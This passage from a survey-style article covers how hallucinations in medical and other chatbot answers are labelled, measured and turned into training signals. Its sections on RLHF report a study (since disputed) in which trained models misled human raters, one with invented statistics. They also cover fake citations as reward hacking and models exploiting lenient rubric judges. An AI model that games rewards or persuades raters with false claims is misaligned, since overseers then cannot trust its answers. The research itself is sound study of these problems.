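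3. The researchers pooled 834 sections for a second look. The annotators had disagreed about 402 of them, and only the judge had objected to another 389. In most of the rest, neither people nor the judge had flagged an error that the prompt should have produced.
4. A medical expert and a fact-checker each adjudicated every section in the pool. The medical experts relied on what they knew, while the fact-checkers had to look for a trusted source. Both saw the comments that annotators or the judge had written.

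One answer listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. The judge objected that ulcerative colitis doesn't usually cause them. The medical expert at first saw no error but agreed after reading the objection, explaining that ulcerative colitis affects a part of the gut well past where the body absorbs fat.

First-pass annotators gave the same label 85% of the time, but their alpha was only 0.15 because nearly all of that agreement was on sections that looked fine. They were unanimous on 1,339 sections and marked six of those wrong. The researchers then built two sets of reference labels, one from the medical experts' decisions and one from the fact-checkers', and scored everyone against both.

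| Checker | Precision (medical experts / fact-checkers) | Recall (medical experts / fact-checkers) |
|---|---|---|
| One first-pass annotator | 87% / 75% | 21% / 20% |
| The GPT-5 judge that helped fill the pool | 90% / 90% | 71% / 80% |
| GPT-5, nine new runs (median) | 82% / 81% | 67% / 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, nine runs (median) | 83% / 81% | 59% / 65% |

A person who flagged something was usually right, but each person missed about four out of five errors. Many of the missed errors were serious. Before reading any comments, the medical experts said that 35% of the sections they reviewed contained an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

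The medical professionals in the first pass had the lowest recall, at 11 to 12%, compared with 22 to 23% for the students and 35 to 37% for the AI researchers. The professionals may have relied on memory because, unlike the other two groups, they didn't have to find at least one source for each answer. Their medical training probably didn't make them worse at the task. The groups also labelled different sections, so their results are only loosely comparable, but they still support requiring every annotator to look things up.

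Ratings of whole answers hid even more. Among short answers in which every section contained an error, the most common overall rating was "accurate".

The judge could not replace people either, since it passed 173 sections in which medical experts found an error. But without adjudication it would have looked useless. Its precision was 2% when measured against only the sections on which the annotators were unanimous, because almost every real error it found counted as a false alarm.

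### How far to trust the 20%

Several features of the study could have raised or lowered the 20% figure. Adjudicators reviewed only items that someone had questioned or that were supposed to contain a planted error. They did not see roughly 900 other sections, so any errors in those are missing from the reference labels. If one in ten of those sections contained an error, first-pass recall would fall from 21% to about 19%.

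The adjudicators may also have found errors too readily. Only medical experts who saw no error or were unsure were asked to judge again, assuming the comments were correct. The share of sections judged to contain errors rose from 65% before the comments to 85% after them. But even if all those changes were mistakes, and no first-pass annotator had flagged those sections, recall would rise only to about 27%.

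The two groups also used different definitions of an error. First-pass annotators did not have to check references, and missing information did not count as an error for them. Adjudicators could count a nonexistent study as a minor error. Among the sections that medical experts judged wrong, about a fifth had a comment about a citation and about a fifth had one about missing information. Excluding all of these sections could raise recall to roughly 37% at most. First-pass annotators probably missed most of the errors, but the "one in five" estimate is too exact.

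The judge's scores need more caution because the judge helped build the labels it was scored against. Those labels could include errors that only this judge noticed, but not errors that only some other checker would have noticed. The new runs are a fairer test. Their recall was lower, but still about three times that of a person. Some of their apparent false alarms may be real errors that no one adjudicated.

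Adjudicators also disagreed with each other. When two medical experts reviewed the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, with an alpha of 0.05. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time, and their counts give an alpha of about 0.15. One chatbot claimed that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue. A fact-checker found no mention of this on major hospitals' websites and called the claim a fabrication, but a medical expert said it was a possible complication. In cases like this, developers should keep both judgments and the reasons for them, because a majority vote would hide a real medical question.

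### Errors in data that people had already checked

Cecil and Freedman also ran their judge on MedExpert, an existing set of 540 medical questions and answers. Clinicians had labelled the answers in their own specialties, prenatal care and mental health, by highlighting each passage they considered false and giving a reason (*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, 2026). The judge flagged 65 sections that the clinicians had left unmarked, and new medical experts agreed with 51 of those flags (78%).

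The experts saw only sections where the judge and the original label differed, so this does not mean that 78% of MedExpert's labels are wrong. Some of the disputes were also about what counts as an error. MedExpert's clinicians were looking for errors that could harm patients, while a few of the new errors concerned minor details, such as the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around a fetus. Another concerned how much bleeding is normal after that test, which could matter a great deal. The judge had also found no error in 59 sections where the original clinicians had marked one, and the new experts found an error in 32 of them.

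Annotators miss errors outside medicine too. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) rechecked an older set of news summaries for *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. They had a model suggest as many errors as it could, then removed the wrong suggestions themselves because they thought the labelling was too hard for crowd workers. Of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had marked as consistent with the article, 128 contained errors. Across the whole set, the number of known errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. They also dropped 181 examples in which they couldn't decide whether a suggestion was right.

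By that count, the earlier labels covered about three quarters of the errors, far more than one in five. The summaries were short and the annotators had the article to hand, while the medical annotators had long answers to check and had to decide what to look up. A developer can't apply a recall figure from one task to another.

The errors that people overlook tend to be small departures from a source, like the ten days in the amoxicillin answer. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) examines a refined version of the labels in RAGTruth, a widely used set of answers based on supplied documents. The refined labels differ from the originals in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of these the original annotators had marked nothing. Of the newly marked passages, 39% generalized beyond the document, 25% had a faulty number or faulty logic, and 18% stated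 an inference as a fact.

Annotators show the same pattern when they search for anything rare. The routine labels in *WhoSaidIt* had precision above 0.9 for eight of nine attributes, but recall was often around 0.5. Annotators had to review more than 10,000 items, and some missed obvious clues, such as an Italian speaker's remark that something didn't look vegetarian.

Tiredness probably contributes to missed errors. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), automated fact-checkers matched the reference labels for long factual answers better than human annotators did, and the paper suggests time limits and fatigue as reasons. It also cites Hosking and colleagues, who found that a model's assertive tone can change how many errors people perceive. Shorter batches and a required source for each claim should help with both problems.

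### When high agreement means easy errors

If annotators overlook subtle errors, high agreement between them may only mean that the errors in a batch were obvious. Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) make this argument about Persian idioms and proverbs in *FFE-HALLU*. In one of their tests, six models had to find a Persian equivalent for each of 200 English sayings. Two native speakers labelled every output as correct, incorrect (a real saying with the wrong meaning) or hallucinated (no such saying exists, or the model had translated word for word). A third settled disagreements.

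| Model | Outputs hallucinated | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 94% | 96% | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 89% | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 88% | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 92% | 0.87 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31% | 91% | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25% | 90% | 0.80 |

Hosseini and colleagues observe that people agreed most about Qwen, the weakest model, and conclude that its fabrications were easy to recognize, while stronger models produced more borderline cases. This is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly. Raw agreement hardly differs among the other models, and kappa is lowest for Qwen. When almost every output is a hallucination, two annotators will agree most of the time by chance. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 90% for Qwen and 50% for GPT-4.1. A better test would compare blatant and subtle errors from the same model.

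The evidence that annotators receive can affect their agreement more than the model does. Alansari and colleagues gave verified answers and supporting evidence to two annotators for the Arabic questions in HalluScoring 2026, and kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for all 17 models. The medical annotators, whose alpha was 0.15, had to work out for themselves which claims were doubtful. Comparing a response with a verified answer is much easier, so the higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the Arabic annotators were more careful.

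A developer therefore shouldn't raise annotator agreement by discarding disputed items. In MDHJudgments, that would have left six errors in 1,339 sections.

### Planted errors and natural errors

Finding enough natural errors takes time, so researchers often make their own. Belikova and Rykov distinguish errors that a model makes in ordinary use, errors that researchers provoke by arranging the conditions, and errors that someone constructs on purpose. Researchers know where the planted errors are, which makes recall easy to calculate, but these errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

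Automatic detectors often catch errors written on request more easily than natural ones. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on HaluEval, a dataset in which a model had been asked to write wrong answers, and it reached an F1 of 0.996 on the test questions. The same method scored only about 0.67 on two datasets of natural errors. HaluEval's much shorter reference passages could explain part of the gap, but even on the natural errors with the shortest passages, the score was only 0.73.

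*DetailVerifyBench* (2026) reports a wider gap for long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an F1 of 0.64 at locating inserted errors and 0.10 at locating real ones. The models ranked in much the same order on both, so inserted errors can help a developer choose between detectors, even though scores on them overstate how well any detector works.

The gap may not exist for every kind of error. *HALLMARK* (2026) compares planted fake citations with naturally occurring ones by title length, number of authors and year, and finds no clear difference. But it had only about five to 20 naturally occurring examples of each type, so it could easily have missed a difference.

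These results all concern detectors or the texts themselves, and there is much less evidence about people. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) asked people to write wrong answers to questions about images, then mixed them with answers from five models. Annotators agreed more about the human-written answers than about the models' answers, possibly because the writers had aimed for one mistake of a known type in each answer. A model judge was also right more often on the human-written answers (66%) than on the models' answers (46 to 57%), but different judges did well or badly on much the same sets. Mickus and colleagues conclude that human-written errors are a workable substitute for models' own errors when testing detectors. They measured whether annotators agreed, not how many errors they missed, so the study can't show that people catch planted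 errors more easily.

People miss some planted errors. In MDHJudgments, neither the annotators nor the judge found an error in 35 sections where the model was instructed to make one, although it may not always have done so.

Developers can plant errors in a qualification test, or in regular work to check that annotators are still paying attention. To estimate how many natural errors annotators miss, a developer should draw a random sample of real answers, including ones that nobody flagged, and have several people check every claim against sources, with suggestions from a model judge. If this check finds 50 errors and the original annotators had caught 15 of them, their recall is about 30%. With so few errors, the true figure could be anywhere from about 19% to 44%, and it will be lower still if the second check also missed some.

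## Turning expert judgments into training

An annotator's labels don't change a model by themselves. Suppose a pharmacist has checked the chatbot's answer about amoxicillin, marked "the flu virus" and "ten days" as false, and written corrections. A developer can turn that kind of work into training in four ways:

| What the expert provides | What the developer does with it |
|---|---|
| A corrected answer | Trains the model to reproduce it |
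| A choice between two answers | Trains a reward model to predict such choices, then trains the chatbot to score well |
| A label for each claim | Rewards true claims and penalizes false ones |
| Criteria for a good answer | Has a model judge check new answers against the criteria, and uses the result as a reward |

### Corrected answers as examples

The most direct method pairs the patient's question and note with a corrected answer:

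> Amoxicillin is a type of penicillin. It kills bacteria but does not work against viruses such as flu. The dose is 500 mg three times a day for seven days. Your follow-up visit is on 12 May.

The developer gives the model the question, the note and the first part of the answer, then adjusts the model so that the next token becomes more likely. After "three times a day for", training raises the probability of "seven". Training reduces this quantity, added up over the whole answer:

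loss = −Σ log p(next token | question, note and answer so far)

A token to which the model assigned a 90% probability adds only 0.1 to the loss, while one at 10% adds 2.3. Most of the change to the model therefore comes from words to which it assigned a low probability, such as the corrections.

This example is safe because the model can find "seven days" in the note. But suppose an annotator knows the clinic phoned to move the visit to 14 May, and changes the date in the answer. The new answer is true, but training on it teaches the model to state a date it had no way to find.

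In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained on facts it doesn't know. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, short questions such as "Where is Paris located?", repeating each question with ten different sets of sample questions and answers. For each set, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If none of the answers from any set was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then trained copies of the model on different kinds of facts and tested the copies on new questions.

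| Facts in the training examples | Accuracy if training stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| The model's most likely answer was sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| A natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |
| The model's most likely answer was always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Unknown to the model | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned unknown facts slowly, and as it learned them it got worse at questions it could already answer. After 50 passes over unknown facts, it correctly answered only 56% of the test questions whose answers it had known best before training, compared with 96% with early stopping.

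Stopping training early is therefore one remedy, and filtering out the unknown facts is another. Gekhman and colleagues found that removing the unknown facts from mixed training sets made almost no difference if training stopped early, but prevented most of the decline if training continued.

PaLM 2-S is an old model, but other researchers have found related effects. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes evidence that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. It also cites a 2024 finding that when a trained model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses paired with unknown facts in its training data. If so, a developer could change the responses in those examples to "I don't know", and the model should learn to decline similar questions.

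Before training on an expert's correction, a developer can ask the model the same question several times. If it never produces the right answer, the developer should add a source to the prompt or leave the example out. The flu correction would probably pass this test, since many medical texts explain that antibiotics don't work against viruses.

### Choosing between two answers

Experts can usually compare two answers faster than they can write a new one. Suppose the developer has the model answer the patient twice. Answer A is the original, with both errors. Answer B reads:

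> Your note says to take 500 mg of amoxicillin three times a day for seven days and to come back on 12 May. Amoxicillin is an antibiotic, so it treats bacterial infections.

The pharmacist chooses B. A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, converts the difference between the scores into the probability that a person would prefer B:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

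The developer then adjusts the reward model to reduce

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

With invented scores, training might have this effect:

| | Score for A | Score for B | Predicted chance of choosing B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2 | 0.7 | 38% | 0.97 |
| After training | 0.2 | 1.7 | 82% | 0.20 |

After thousands of such comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has read, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that score highly. Some methods skip the reward model and apply much the same formula to the chatbot's own probabilities. Kalai and colleagues note that preference training has reduced some hallucinations, including common misconceptions, so it could well remove the flu claim.

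The pharmacist's choice doesn't include a reason, so the reward model might learn that answers should agree with the note, or only that shorter answers are better. If a hurried rater chooses A because it sounds more complete, the same formula raises the score of an answer with two errors.

### When raters prefer assured answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much errors affect people's ratings. One group of crowd workers rated the overall quality of 900 texts, and another group marked ten types of error in the same texts. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and departures from the source lowered it much less.

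In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write in an authoritative or a cautious tone, then checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowd workers missed more factual errors when the tone was authoritative. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Ratings of quality and assertiveness were correlated at 0.68. This doesn't show that an assured tone raises ratings, since good answers may also sound more assured.

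A model trained on such ratings could learn to sound right without being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with 250 questions each. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Then 35 people had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes per program to decide whether it worked.

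The researchers trained the passage model with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. The programming model received its reward for passing two simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval, all outputs | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
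|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more correct, but people approved them more often. One model supported a wrong answer with invented statistics, and a rater cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

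These figures are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They add in the blog version that they don't question the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The raters did approve more wrong answers, but the experiment can't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

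*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) examines the same incentive in a narrower case. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. An answer with invented references looks well sourced until someone checks them, and developers who collect preferences often skip that check because it is expensive. The paper reports a mild form of this behavior in released models that nobody had deliberately corrupted.

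### Critiques that help raters

A model can speed up checking by writing a critique of each answer for the rater. For answer A, it might write, "The note prescribes seven days, not ten," which the rater could confirm in seconds.

Wen and colleagues list critiques, debates between models, and automatically generated tests among the ways to help raters. They point out that few studies have tried such aids on subtle, misleading errors, and cite work on critiques by Saunders and colleagues (2022) as an exception.

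The medical experts in Cecil and Freedman's study found more errors after reading comments, but the study wasn't designed to test whether critiques make judgments more accurate. The experts' final labels didn't support all of the model judge's objections, so a rater who accepted every one would probably add new mistakes to the training data.

A careful procedure would have raters choose an answer, read the critique, check the evidence it quotes and then choose again. The developer would train on the final choices and use the initial ones to measure how often critiques change raters' minds. Adding a few deliberately false critiques would show whether raters check them.

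If the developer rewards the model that writes critiques only for objections that raters accept, training favors persuasive objections, just as it favors persuasive answers from the chatbot. The developer would do better to reward objections that a second expert has confirmed against a source.

### Scores for each claim

A preference gives the whole answer one score, but claim labels let the developer score each part. Suppose each true claim adds one point and each false claim subtracts one. The original amoxicillin answer gains four points and loses two, and training applies the penalties to the words "the flu virus" and "ten days". The model can then learn to change those words without also learning to avoid the correct dose.

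Annotators can't label every answer that a model generates during training, so the developer trains a reward model on their labels and uses it to score new answers. Wen and colleagues collected only judgments of whole outputs, but they suggest testing whether more detailed feedback makes raters harder to mislead.

Claim scores can also reward unhelpful answers. If each true claim earns a point, the model can raise its score by adding obvious facts, such as that amoxicillin is a medicine. If the developer only penalizes errors, the safest answer is an empty one. A useful reward therefore has to depend on whether the answer covers what the patient asked, and include a sensible penalty for false claims.

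### What a wrong answer should cost

Kalai and colleagues propose adding an instruction to each test question to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so the penalty rises with the required confidence.

At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

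p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

The expected score is above zero only when p is above 0.75. If the instructions give zero for "I don't know" and no penalty for a wrong answer, the expected score is p, so even a wild guess is worth making.

| Chance of being right | Expected score with no penalty | Expected score with a 3-point penalty | Best choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 | "I don't know" |
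| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | Answer |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

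The penalty reverses the ranking of the two OpenAI models tested on SimpleQA. Without it, o4-mini leads by 24 points to 22 for every 100 questions. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 3 × 26 = −56, and o4-mini scores 24 − 3 × 75 = −201. Both would have done better by declining every question and scoring zero, though their instructions didn't mention a penalty.

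Kalai and colleagues designed the rule for tests, but a developer could use the same scores as a training reward. It would then matter how many wrong answers the graders catch. Suppose they catch one in five, roughly the recall of a first-pass annotator in the medical study, and give the other four a point each. On average, a wrong answer would earn

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points

Guessing would then raise the expected score at any level of confidence, despite the penalty. To restore the 75% threshold, each wrong answer that graders catch would have to lose 19 points, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 19 = −3. But graders also mark some correct answers wrong, and each of these would lose 19 points too. Improving the checking is better than raising the penalty that far.

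The rule also gives every "I don't know" the same score, whether the chatbot overlooked the seven days in the note or the question was impossible to answer.

### Criteria written by experts

Experts can also write down in advance what a good answer should include and avoid. A model judge then decides whether each new answer meets each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula for combining the judge's decisions. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for things the answer should avoid:

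reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all weights)

The formula ignores the minus signs when it adds up the weights, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. For the patient's question, a pharmacist might write these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to take 500 mg three times a day | 5 | Met | Met |
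| Says that the course lasts seven days | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Gives 12 May as the date of the visit | 2 | Met | Met |
| Says to get help for a rash or trouble breathing | 4 | Not met | Not met |
| Says that amoxicillin works against viruses | −4 | Not avoided | Avoided |
| **Reward** | | **7/20 = 0.35** | **16/20 = 0.80** |

A common training method has the model write several answers to the same question, then favors those with above-average rewards. Here it would favor B.

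The criteria can detect only the errors the pharmacist expected. If B had also contained the false claim that amoxicillin was first sold in 1750, its reward would still be 0.80. An answer that says "ten days" also scores no worse than one that leaves out the duration, because both miss the same five points. The pharmacist could fix that by adding another negative criterion, "Gives any duration other than seven days".

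Some criteria don't need a model judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that software can check by exact matching from those that require understanding language. For the clinic's chatbot, software could compare the dose, duration and date with known values, and a model judge could assess the claim about viruses. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that training on questions with one checkable answer, such as math problems, is the special case in which a rubric has a single criterion.

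Experts don't have to write the criteria either. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, several models drafted criteria and another step merged them. This is cheaper, but the models may all miss the same errors, while an expert may know which mistakes patients are likely to act on. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a project that used expert-written criteria to train models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The improvement carried over to unfamiliar tests of agents.

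Even with expert criteria, the reward depends on the judge, and physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, for use in Japan. Two physicians graded 911 items for it, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.51 (kappa), where 1 is perfect agreement.

A model judge can agree with physicians about as well as they agree with each other and still make many questionable decisions. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared a judge, Gemma-4-31B, with physicians on the original HealthBench criteria, using the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The judge scored 0.70 against the physicians, who scored 0.67 against each other.

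Judges also differ in strictness. Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original judge, on criteria written for a particular conversation, but stricter on criteria shared between conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical models, found that for all 11 models, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a judge aligned with physicians' labels. Developers should compare models' scores only when the same judge graded them. A model can also learn to exploit a judge's leniency, so physicians should regrade a sample of high-scoring answers throughout training.

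### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI's recent *HealthBench Professional* turns physicians' judgments into criteria. It tests models on work that clinicians bring to ChatGPT: advice on care, writing and documentation, and medical research. A physician writes each conversation, and at least three physicians write and revise its criteria over three phases. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from physicians trying to expose weaknesses in the models.

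More than 260 physicians advise OpenAI on health answers, and they have reviewed over 700,000 sample responses, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). Researchers turn the reviews into criteria, which the company presents as a way to measure progress. It doesn't say that it uses the criteria as a training reward.

Scores have risen quickly, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) show:

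| Model | Average answer length, characters | Score before length adjustment | Score after length adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,616 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,863 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,228 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3,185 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

OpenAI adjusts for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. Answers lose 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowered GPT-5.1's score by more than eight points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 of the older HealthBench criteria to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, and 70% of them described something to include rather than something to avoid, which favors longer answers.

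These scores measure much more than hallucination, because OpenAI's criteria cover accuracy, communication, completeness, and recognition of when a patient needs urgent care. A model can therefore improve its score without making fewer false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 8.7 points higher than GPT-5.5, the largest gain since GPT-5. But on a separate set of conversations in which users had reported factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5. The two tests use different questions, so the comparison is rough.

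Physicians had unlimited time and web access, but their own answers scored 43.7, lower than most of the models. An entirely true answer can lose points for what it leaves out, so the lower score doesn't mean that the physicians stated more falsehoods. The Decoder also cautions that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it.

A developer who wants to track hallucinations with criteria like these should report scores for the criteria about false claims separately. *Does the Citation Matter?* does something similar when it repeats an analysis without the criteria about seeking care. For the amoxicillin answers, a separate score would show that answer A made a false claim about viruses and answer B did not, whether or not either one mentioned a rash.

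## Collecting error reports from users

Experts see only the answers that a developer sends them, which probably don't include the patient's conversation about amoxicillin. But the patient has the doctor's note and a seven-day supply of pills, and may realize that "ten days" was wrong when the pills run out. Whether the developer learns of the error depends on what the patient does next and how much of that the developer records.

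### What each channel records

| Channel | What a person might do | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs down | Press the button under the answer | Someone disliked this answer |
| Reason menu | Choose "not factually correct" | The complaint is about truth, not tone or length |
| Free text | Write "wrong number of days" | Roughly which claim is wrong |
| Web form | Paste a link to the conversation and describe the problem | Which conversation to open, and the user's account of it |
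| Support ticket | Send the company an email | The user's account and an address for questions, but perhaps not the conversation |
| Correction in the chat | Type "The note says seven days" | The wrong claim and the right one, if anyone finds the message |
| Privacy request | Ask the company to correct a false statement about oneself | The statement and the person it concerns |

OpenAI's current help page on reporting content tells ChatGPT users to press thumbs down, tap "Select an issue", choose "Safety or Legal concern" and follow the prompts. Users can also fill in a web form, and people who open a shared conversation can report it. All these instructions concern content that may break the law or OpenAI's terms, so a patient who wants to report a wrong duration would need to look for a more suitable option in the menu.

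OpenAI tells users who report errors that its Model Quality team may review reported websites and other content, and may apply filters to keep ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources. It doesn't promise a reply or a corrected answer. Filtering sources could help if ChatGPT had copied the flu claim from a bad website, but it wouldn't fix the error about the ten days, because the chatbot misread a correct doctor's note.

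Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* suggests giving a thumbs down or sending an email. The company behind the chatbot Pi asks users to log a "quality bug" with as much detail as they can, which takes longer but gives a reviewer more information.

### Quick ratings and little discussion

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) examines ChatGPT's feedback features as they were in May 2023, six months after the chatbot's release. It reports a survey of 526 users about three kinds of feedback: thumbs up or down, written comments, and ratings of whether a regenerated answer was better than the first.

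| Kind of feedback | Had ever given it | Of those, gave it at least about half the times they used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | 76.0% | 53.3% |
| Rating a regenerated answer | 62.9% | 47.4% |
| Written comment | 29.0% | 26.4% |

Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the design encourages quick, frequent, individual ratings and discourages discussion among users. Users also couldn't change their feedback after sending it, so someone who gave an answer a thumbs up and later discovered an error couldn't withdraw the rating. Only 11% of those who had written comments said they had heard back from OpenAI.

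The researchers based their conclusion about design on their analysis of the interface. They didn't test different interfaces on different groups, so the survey can't show that another design would have produced more discussion. Some details of the interface have also changed, and by May 2024 OpenAI had replaced a text box with a menu of reasons.

The 76% counts participants who had ever rated an answer, so it isn't a reporting rate either. The researchers had also asked some participants about feedback when selecting them. More than three quarters of participants were under 35, and 41% had used AI or data science tools in some depth before ChatGPT. Among 78 respondents who hadn't given feedback, 35% didn't know they could, which was the most common reason. A more visible button might bring in reports from people who would otherwise not send any.

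### Corrections typed into the chat

Many users never press a button but reply to the chatbot instead. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for this kind of implicit feedback in two public collections of conversations. WildChat's users got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their conversations. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models. The researchers sorted users' messages into five kinds of feedback, shown here with invented examples:

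| Kind of feedback | What the patient might type |
|---|---|
| Points out an error and corrects it | "No, the note says seven days" |
| Points out an error only | "That's not right" |
| Rephrases the question | "How many days did my doctor write?" |
| Asks for missing information | "Should I take it with food?" |
| Praises the answer | "Thanks, that's clear" |

They then labelled every user message after the first in 74 LMSYS conversations and 34 from WildChat.

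| User's message | LMSYS messages with feedback | WildChat messages with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Later messages often contained negative feedback, and praise was rare. But these figures are not error rates. The definition is broad enough to include a request to label a chart's axis, which is at most a complaint about completeness. Satisfied users may also leave early, so long conversations may overrepresent users who are still trying to get what they want. The LMSYS conversations also came from an earlier study that had already identified feedback in them.

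Refusals explain little of the users' dissatisfaction. Models declined to answer less than 3% of the time, and the rate was about the same whether users went on to complain, praise the answer or do neither. Praise can also be misleading. Some LMSYS users praised a model for going along with a harmful request, and a patient who mistakenly believes that amoxicillin treats flu might thank the chatbot for agreeing.

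Developers can't read every conversation to find corrections, so Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, look for them. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged actually contained feedback. By the paper's counts, more than 60% of all messages contained feedback, so picking messages at random would have been about as precise. Current models may well do better. The researchers also trained models on what users had said, with mixed results.

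### How often users notice and report errors

Users can report only the errors they notice. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a 2025 survey of chatbot users, 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% weren't sure. Of those who had, 58% gave poor content quality as the main sign. Such a survey can't measure how many errors people miss, because someone who believed every false answer would truthfully report having seen none.

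In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), participants reviewed their own conversations and flagged any hallucinations in each of the assistant's turns. Other annotators did the same for conversations in which a program had played the user. The human conversations had more flagged hallucinations, and the paper concludes that human users are more likely to detect them. But it also reports that people asked more specific questions, such as requests for a weather forecast or a web address, and that these led to more hallucinations. The higher count could therefore reflect more errors, better detection or both.

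A direct test of whether users notice errors would give people ordinary tasks and answers with known errors, without mentioning errors until afterwards. Raters in the experiments by Wen and colleagues had an easier task because they knew they were judging correctness. Yet even before the model underwent the disputed training, they approved more than 40% of its wrong answers about passages. Users who only want to know when to take a pill will probably notice fewer errors than those raters did.

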